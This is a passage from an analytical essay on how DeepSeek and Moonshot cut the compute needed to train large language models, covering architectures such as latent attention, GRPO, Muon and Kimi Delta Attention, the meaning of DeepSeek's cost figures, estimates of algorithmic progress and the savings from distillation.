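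The rule of thumb slightly understates the speed. It omits the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which raise the total from 222 billion to the 250 billion FLOP per token given above. The GPU-hours also include about 124,000 for later stages of training. Adding the attention comparisons and removing those hours gives a speed of 386 trillion FLOP per second. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion on the cluster, or 39% of the 16-bit speed. (They also give a figure of 432 trillion, which counts some attention operations that the model does not need.) All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, but they are consistent with one another.

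A utilization of 39% is within the usual range for large training runs and a little above what Denain and Wu assumed for the H800. DeepSeek's engineering, helped by 8-bit arithmetic, therefore brought a restricted chip up to about normal performance. V3's small number of active parameters explains its low compute needs more than utilization does.

### Reinforcement learning in R1

DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers software can check. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This requires comparing the reward for each answer with the reward expected for that problem. The standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the expected reward. The second model is often about as large as the first, so it greatly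 increases the memory and compute required.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had first used in early 2024 for a small mathematics model, does without the second model. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

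Suppose the model answers a question eight times. The two right answers each earn a reward of 1, and the six wrong ones earn 0. Subtracting the mean reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in an answer more or less likely according to that answer's score.

If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also needs many answers to every question, and each may run to thousands of tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore call inference speed a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. Latent attention and other methods that make inference more efficient therefore also reduce the compute needed to train a reasoning model.

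### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). Their main innovation is in how they process long texts. Both accept up to a million tokens, and at that length, comparing each new token with every earlier one would take up most of the compute. To avoid this, V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer.

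In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small, fast scoring step (the "lightning indexer") ranks these entries for each new token, and the main attention calculation uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to use them all. Compression loses detail, so both kinds of layer also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed.

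DeepSeek estimates the savings at a million tokens by comparison with V3.2, an updated V3 that already used a form of sparse attention.

| | FLOP per generated token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

V4-Pro's savings depend on the text being long. With short texts, the active parameters account for most of the compute, and V4-Pro has about a third more of them than V3.2. So an AI agent working through a large body of code would need much less compute than with V3.2, but a chatbot answering a one-line question could need more.

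In training, the largest change was the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters in response to measured errors. The usual optimizer, AdamW, calculates each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and rescales the adjustment so that it is about equally strong in all directions, instead of letting a few dominate. DeepSeek reports faster learning and greater stability but doesn't say how much compute this saved. Muon needs the complete matrix in one place, while large training runs normally divide it among many chips, so DeepSeek had to rewrite the software that divides it. The new version uses up to 10% more memory for some parameters.

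V4 also stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as 8-bit ones. DeepSeek introduced the rounding after the main training run, in the later stages of training, so that the model could adapt to it. The calculations are no faster on existing chips, but DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make them a third more efficient.

DeepSeek also improved the overlap of communication and calculation, which made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as with strong software that lacks this feature. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep communication from delaying 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of calculation. A chip working at the speed of V3's training run would need about 63 gigabytes per second. The H800 has 200 gigabytes per second in each direction inside a server and 50 between servers. A limit on link speed like the one in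 the October 2022 rule therefore slows a developer with such software fairly little, at least for this type of model.

V4-Flash shows the combined effect on training most clearly. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of V3's total. Its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's own tests, though better training data also contributed to this. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3, so DeepSeek did not use its better methods only to reduce training compute.

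V3 had trained without serious interruptions, but at V4's size the error repeatedly jumped during training. DeepSeek found two remedies that worked, though it did not fully understand why. One slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the software turns it on only after a jump.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a single figure for the gain in training, an "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times that of K2. K3's methods should therefore reach a given performance with about 40% of the compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed across the whole field halved every eight months, which would be a 2.8-fold gain over the year between K2 and K3. Moonshot did not use the gain to save compute. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the 104 billion that are active are over three times as many as K2's active parameters, so each token of training text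 took over three times as much compute.

Part of the gain comes from an even sparser mixture of experts, with 16 of 896 experts running for each token. Another part comes from Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on groups of earlier layers. In most models, each layer instead adds its output to a running total, in which the contributions of early layers become increasingly hard to distinguish. In an earlier experiment by Moonshot, a model with Attention Residuals needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If the same holds for K3, this feature accounts for a factor of 1.25, and everything else, including better training data, for a factor of 2.

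For long texts, Moonshot took a different approach from DeepSeek. Three quarters of K3's attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which has no growing cache. Each head keeps one table of numbers S, 128 by 128, and updates it with every token. It first fades the old contents, each row at its own rate. It then looks up what the faded table S′ returns for the new token's key k, compares the result with the token's value v, and writes in the difference:

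S = S′ + β k (v − kᵀS′)

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to write. Because the table never grows, the work per token is the same at the start of a text as after a million tokens. But a table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot kept DeepSeek's latent attention in the remaining layers.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that K3 needs 27 kilobytes of memory per token plus a fixed 222 megabytes, while a version with latent attention in every layer would need 105 kilobytes per token. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 28 gigabytes instead of 107. Below about 2,900 tokens, K3 needs more memory than that version would.

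Like DeepSeek, Moonshot switched K3 to 4-bit parameters after the main training run. The parameters still fill about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on at least 64 connected chips. Few organisations have the hardware to run K3 well, although anyone can download it.

### Which methods were new

Most of these methods improve on published ideas. The table lists what each one mainly saves and what it builds on.

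| Method | Used in | Mainly saves | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of many small experts | V2 and later, K2, K3 | Training and inference | Mixture-of-experts models since 2017 |
| Latent attention | V2, V3, K2, K3 | Inference | Heads that share keys and values (2019) |
| 8-bit training | V3 | Training | Nvidia's 8-bit software |
| DualPipe | V3 | Training | Earlier schedules that reduce waiting |
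| GRPO | R1, V4 | Reinforcement learning | Proximal policy optimization (2017) |
| Compressed attention | V4 | Inference on long texts | DeepSeek's sparse attention (2025) |
| Muon | K2, V4, K3 | Training | Small-scale work from 2024 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | K3 | Inference on long texts | Gated DeltaNet, which fades the whole table at one rate |
| Attention Residuals | K3 | Training | Standard connections between layers |

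Latent attention and DeepSeek's compressed attention come closest to new inventions. 8-bit training was a known technique that DeepSeek made work at a new scale. Nvidia's software had supported it for some time, but Zhao and colleagues know of no open large model before V3 that was trained with it. The leading American companies publish little about their methods, so outsiders can't tell which of these techniques those companies already had.

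### Why the gains come suddenly and spread quickly

Outsiders can see a company acquiring more chips, because chips leave shipping records and data centres need buildings and power. They cannot see a better method until its developer publishes it or releases a model that uses it. Developers also tend to release many improvements at once. DeepSeek, for example, tested each of its techniques on small models, adjusted them briefly at larger scale and then combined them in one full training run. Small savings compound, so four methods that each save 20% of the compute save 59% when combined.

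Some large gains come from small changes. The software for Kimi Delta Attention has to divide by the amount of fading, and if a row fades almost to nothing, the result is too large for 16-bit numbers. Moonshot's earlier version therefore did part of the calculation on the chip's slower, general-purpose units. In K3, Moonshot changed one line in a formula to limit how much a row can fade with each token. All of the calculation could then run on the units for matrix multiplication, which are about 15 times as fast as the general-purpose units on an H100. Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, describes this as an order-of-magnitude gain in hardware use, though it applies only to part of the attention calculation.

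AI models now do some of this work. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the short programs that run directly on the chip. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a test in which K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse attention by 55%.

Specialists had more warning than the public. DeepSeek had published latent attention and its version of mixture-of-experts with V2, months before V3. Moonshot released a small model with Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, nine months before K3. But nobody outside the companies knew how well the methods would work together in a large model.

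Copying a published method takes little work, since its developer often releases the code too. DeepSeek released its software for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts, and Moonshot released the kernels for Kimi Delta Attention. Methods that work on an existing model spread fastest. A developer that already has a trained model can apply GRPO to it within weeks. Moonshot contributed code for K3 to vLLM, a widely used open program for running models, so other operators could use it immediately.

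Changes to a model's basic design take longer, because they usually require a new training run. V3's main run alone lasted about 54 days. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), which combines latent attention with a very sparse mixture of experts, appeared seven months after V3's report. K2 used the Muon optimizer, which DeepSeek then adopted for V4. Smaller developers have also adopted such changes. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model planned for 75 days of training on 1,024 H200s. It cites Moonshot's results as a reason for using 64 attention heads, half as many as V3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopted Kimi Delta Attention in November 2026, thirteen months after its publication. Tests on small models had shown gains of 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics over Gated DeltaNet.

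## What DeepSeek's cost figures count, and whether its gains were ahead of the trend

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. After R1's release, many commentators compared this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend on developing a model. DeepSeek estimated its figure by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) by an assumed rental price of $2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the total into three stages.

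| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which makes the model a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The whole training job takes about 57 days on all 2,048 chips of DeepSeek's cluster. The $5.576 million is roughly what someone who already knew exactly what to run would pay to rent such a cluster for two months.

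The number of hours is believable. It implies a normal utilization of about 39%, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts from standard formulas that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. (The same formulas give a cost of only $2.9 million, because they assume cheaper compute.)

Other developers' training runs cost similar amounts when counted the same way. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, a smaller open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million. Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model, took about 6 million H200-hours, or $12 million.

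### What the V3 figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the report that the total covers only "the official training of DeepSeek-V3". It excludes earlier research and test runs comparing designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the training of the R1-type model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. Failed attempts at the main run probably cost little, since V3 trained without serious interruptions.

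The research is a much larger omission. If the final run accounted for 10–23% of V3's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu, that compute would have cost $24–56 million, including the final run.

Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, made the same objection. Gregory Allen directs an AI centre at CSIS. The $5.576 million, he told the committee, omits hundreds of experiments, so it is unfair to compare it with American companies' total development costs. (He also said it omits post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 hours of that.)

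Allen cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources for its count of 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The estimate works out at about $27,000 per chip, so a cluster of 2,048 chips would have cost around $55 million.

| What is counted | Amount | Basis |
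|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at $2 each |
| Research compute, including the final run | $24–56 million | Final run's share as at other companies |
| Buying a cluster of 2,048 chips | About $55 million | Average cost per chip in SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| All servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | $1.63 billion | SemiAnalysis |

Counting the full $1.63 billion as V3's cost would be as misleading as using the $5.576 million figure, because the same servers also ran DeepSeek's other models and High-Flyer's trading. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The lower end of that range fits the middle rows of the table.

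A developer that already knows the methods, many of which DeepSeek published, could repeat the final run for a few million dollars, but one that had to find them first would also need the research budget. To keep a company from repeating V3, export controls would have to deny it about 2,000 chips for two months, which is hard to enforce. Allen cites reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

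Some critics doubted that DeepSeek had used H800s. The company had a reason to hide any H100s because, as Allen pointed out, disclosing them would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. He still thought DeepSeek had probably used many H800s, because much of its engineering makes sense only for chips with slow links between them. Which of the two chips it used hardly affects the cost, since they have the same peak speed.

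### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost eight months after it released the model. The version of the R1 paper that it posted in January 2025 gave no figure, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in September, gave a cost of $294,000 for training on 512 H800 chips.

R1's training cost covers only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Before rounding, the two costs total $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%.

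*China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* gives running times of 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and 80 hours for R1 itself. On 512 chips at $2 per chip per hour, R1-Zero cost about $203,000 and R1 about $82,000. So the R1 figure, unlike V3's, includes one large experiment. But the two runs leave only about $9,000 of the total for everything else, which is too little for much other research. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek also used A100s to prepare a smaller prototype. The total probably excludes that work.

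The amount is plausible for this kind of training. MiniMax spent three weeks on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, also with 512 H800s, and put the cost at $530,000. Adding reasoning was cheap for a company that already had a good base model, but a company without one would first have had to pay for a model like V3.

### How researchers measure progress in efficiency

Whether V3 was a sudden gain depends on how fast efficiency was already improving. Researchers express an improvement as a multiple, so a method that needs a third of the compute is a 3× gain.

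Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate in March 2024, nine months before V3. They collected 231 results from language models on standard test texts, spanning 2012 to 2023, and added time to the scaling law for a model's error L:

L = (A/N^α) e^(−at) + (B/D^β) e^(−bt)

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. As t grows, the two exponential factors shrink the error just as a larger model or more data would. The "effective" number of parameters therefore doubles every T_N = (α/a) ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data every T_D = (β/b) ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add up:

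1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The fit gave a central estimate of 8.4 months for the doubling time of effective compute, usually rounded to eight, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

The method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which is false, as Anson Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He cites Parker Whitfill, who showed that this error could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. With updated data, the 95% interval also widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

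A simpler method is to pick a level of ability and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. This leaves very few data points for each level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applied this method at many levels of a broad index of abilities. The median gain was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Its forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the article argued that even the lower rates overstate how fast developers catch up.

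Most other recent estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and estimates about 3.5× a year by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A second study by Ho and others in 2025 gave 6×, and Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Part of the increase comes from including post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

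### GPT-4 against V3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It has never published the model's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 came out 21 months later and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it needed 6.4 times less. If the required compute halves every eight months, the expected saving over 21 months is:

2^(21/8) ≈ 6.2

On this comparison, V3 was almost exactly on the trend that Ho and colleagues had published before its release. But the test is lenient, because their interval of 5 to 14 months would allow any saving from 2.8-fold to 18-fold.

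The difference looked much larger in dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, at least 18 times V3's figure. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, GPT-4's final run would have cost only about $36 million. Either Altman was counting more than the final run, or OpenAI paid more for each operation, as one would expect with GPT-4's older chips.

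Other estimates of the yearly gain predict very different savings over the same 21 months:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Predicted saving over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 6.2× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 9× |
| Ho's second study, 2025 | 6× | 23× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 56× |
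| MIRI, median | 16× | 128× |

V3's 6.4-fold saving looks small against the faster rates, but that figure understates the true saving. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with less compute than it used.

It is fairer to compare V3 with a model of similar quality. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Allen judged the company's January 2025 models to be level with the best American ones of summer 2024. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months before V3. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, it falls only 1.8-fold in seven. V3 would be on trend if GPT-4o had taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If GPT-4o took as much compute as GPT-4, V3's saving was 3.5 times what the trend predicts.

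OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's compute either, so nobody outside the company can settle this. Scientific American reports that rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars. At V3's cost per FLOP, $20–50 million would buy 3.6 to 9 times V3's compute, which would put V3 two to five times ahead of the 2024 trend. A saving of that size would be less surprising at the faster rates. Over seven months, 10× a year gives a 3.8-fold saving and 16× a year gives a 5-fold one. However, researchers calculated those rates after V3's release, probably from data that included V3.

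R1 is compared here with OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Ho finds it less mysterious that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months if efficiency improves several-fold a year, particularly if DeepSeek used distillation. But R1 came out only four months after the first preview of o1, and even a 10× yearly gain would cut the compute needed by only slightly more than half in that time. General progress can explain R1 only if o1 hadn't needed much more compute than R1.

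Some of the gain looked sudden only because American companies, as Allen told the committee, already understood some of DeepSeek's improvements but had not disclosed them. He said other improvements were new.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by researchers at MIT, traces most of the gains behind the trend of steady halving to just two changes, although such a trend suggests a stream of new ideas. The gains from these two changes depend on the amount of compute.

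The MIT group took small language models and replaced individual features with older versions. Most of these features gave a gain of less than 2×. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a gain of 7.9×, but multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7×. The combined savings from several methods can therefore be much smaller than the product of their individual savings, and this may apply to V3's methods too.

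The group then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, using the Transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The reason is that the Transformer's error falls more steeply as compute grows. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. If the old method uses C, the new one matches it with an amount proportional to C^(a/b), so the gain is:

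f ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

For example, if a is three quarters of b, the gain grows with the fourth root of compute, so 10,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger.

The second change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A rule from 2020 led them to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rule in 2022, and this correction also matters more in larger runs.

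The MIT group extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer accounts for a 352× efficiency gain, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7× and everything else for 2.6×, for a combined gain of about 3,360×. Ho and colleagues' trend gives 22,000× for the same period. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain might be only 20×, less than the 32× expected from ten years of hardware progress.

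These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond them. A small error in the measured slopes would change these figures considerably. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

If the finding holds, it weakens the trend test. Developers' compute budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, and larger budgets would have increased the gain from the Transformer even without new inventions. The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×. A halving every eight months may therefore not apply to a company whose compute has stopped growing.

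Training V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the MIT group's reference point for 2023, well above the scale at which these methods become effective. DeepSeek had fewer resources than OpenAI, but unlike many university groups, it had enough to get nearly the full benefit of the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

A developer that is short of compute can also miss good methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that yields a 2× gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 1,000× gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with only enough compute for small tests might drop it.

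### The part played by data

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule were public before GPT-4 came out, so neither is likely to explain why V3 needed less compute. Better training data is a stronger candidate. Ho points out that GPT-2 and V3 are almost six years apart, and that a gain of 10× a year would make V3's methods a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two models' designs do not differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large. Over the same period, developers went from barely sorted web pages to heavily filtered text and artificial text written for particular tasks.

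Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of model design and training data. They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. They also compared OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that software had filtered for its effect on model performance. Changing the data made the larger difference. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data, and work on model design mattered much less.

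The MIT group is more cautious. It cites an earlier comparison in which the efficiency of most web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three, though a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens could therefore account for a good part of its sixfold saving over GPT-4, but nobody has measured how much.

### The falling price of using a model

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency would suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched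 that score for 0.04 cents per question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall.

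Prices of this kind are a poor guide to what a model cost to train, because they also depend on profit margins, chip costs and the efficiency of inference. A developer can lower the price of use by spending more on training, such as by training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. So DeepSeek's low prices for users were not evidence that V3 had been cheap to train.

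*The Price of Progress* (2025) separates some of these causes. In its data, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about 3-fold a year to better methods, after limiting the data to open-weight models, where competition keeps margins low, and adjusting for cheaper hardware.

That figure is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold and to a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, calls the agreement a coincidence, because those two estimates concern training and this one concerns inference. The essay accepts the figure for inference but attributes most of it to distillation, in which small, cheap models learn from the outputs of stronger ones.

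## Copying methods and training on stronger models' outputs

R1 came close to o1 within four months partly because o1 already existed. A follower can reproduce methods that a leader has shown to work, and it can train a model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). Either way, catching up takes fewer resources than going first. But these approaches narrow a compute gap only if they help the follower more than the leader.

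### Reproducing known methods

A follower with a leader's complete recipe would need compute only for the final training run, which is a small part of the compute the leader used for research. In practice, followers learn only parts of the recipe, from papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. They also learn from seeing that a rival's product works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because laboratories put real effort into something once another laboratory has shown it is possible.

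A well-documented case of copying methods involves AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the outline of its design but not the detailed architecture or training methods. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The team got close with less compute, but it did not match AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind published its methods, and may not have done so afterwards.

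The reasoning models that followed o1 appeared faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a preview of R1 online in November. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, an academic paper from March 2025, cites a December "roadmap" for reproducing o1 and a reasoning model that Moonshot presented in January. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags are longer. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that training o1 took ten times as much.

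OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so its rivals had to find a training method themselves, though knowing that reasoning could be trained apparently helped them a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple method. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, its experimental version, only for correct final answers and for using the right format, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

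Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything they need.

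Methods and people also move from followers to leaders. Leading companies read the followers' papers, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, so pay draws talent towards the companies that already have the most compute.

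### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. The developer collects questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then removes bad answers, for example by checking mathematical results or running code. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining answers in much the same way as on any other text. The student predicts each token of the teacher's answer, and the software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the error. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to reason in similar steps.

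*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to developers short of compute because they can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it as often as they like.

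A more thorough form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba used it for its smaller models. The student first learned from the teacher's finished answers. It then wrote answers of its own, and at each token the software compared the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. The size of the disagreement is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form, with p(x) as the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) as the student's, it is:

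D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and D is zero when the two models assign them the same probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce D. This gives the student a detailed correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning with checked answers gives it one reward for a whole answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

The difference in cost is large. Alibaba continued training the same partly trained version of Qwen3-8B in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions.

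| Training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% |
| With distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. It also let the student model solve more problems. Given 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the distilled model solved 93.3% of them at least once, up from 90.0% before distillation, while reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged.

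The 1,800 hours don't include training either the teacher (a larger Qwen3 model) or the student's base model. Qwen3-8B had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, which by the usual rule of thumb took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as all of V3's training. Distillation saves compute in the later stages, after the base model has been trained.

Alibaba owned its teacher model, so it could read all of the model's output probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models generally provide only the text, so a rival has to use the simpler form of distillation. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

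### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, using about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On H800s at 30% utilization, that is around 700 GPU-hours, or $1,400 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. The table shows how much of R1's ability the distilled models retained.

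| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH, a set of competition problems that R1 could solve nearly all of, but its score on the harder AIME problems was almost two thirds lower than R1's. Epoch AI calculated that an ordinary model would need several times more pre-training compute to match the students on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds or thousands of times more to match them on MATH. A single test can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

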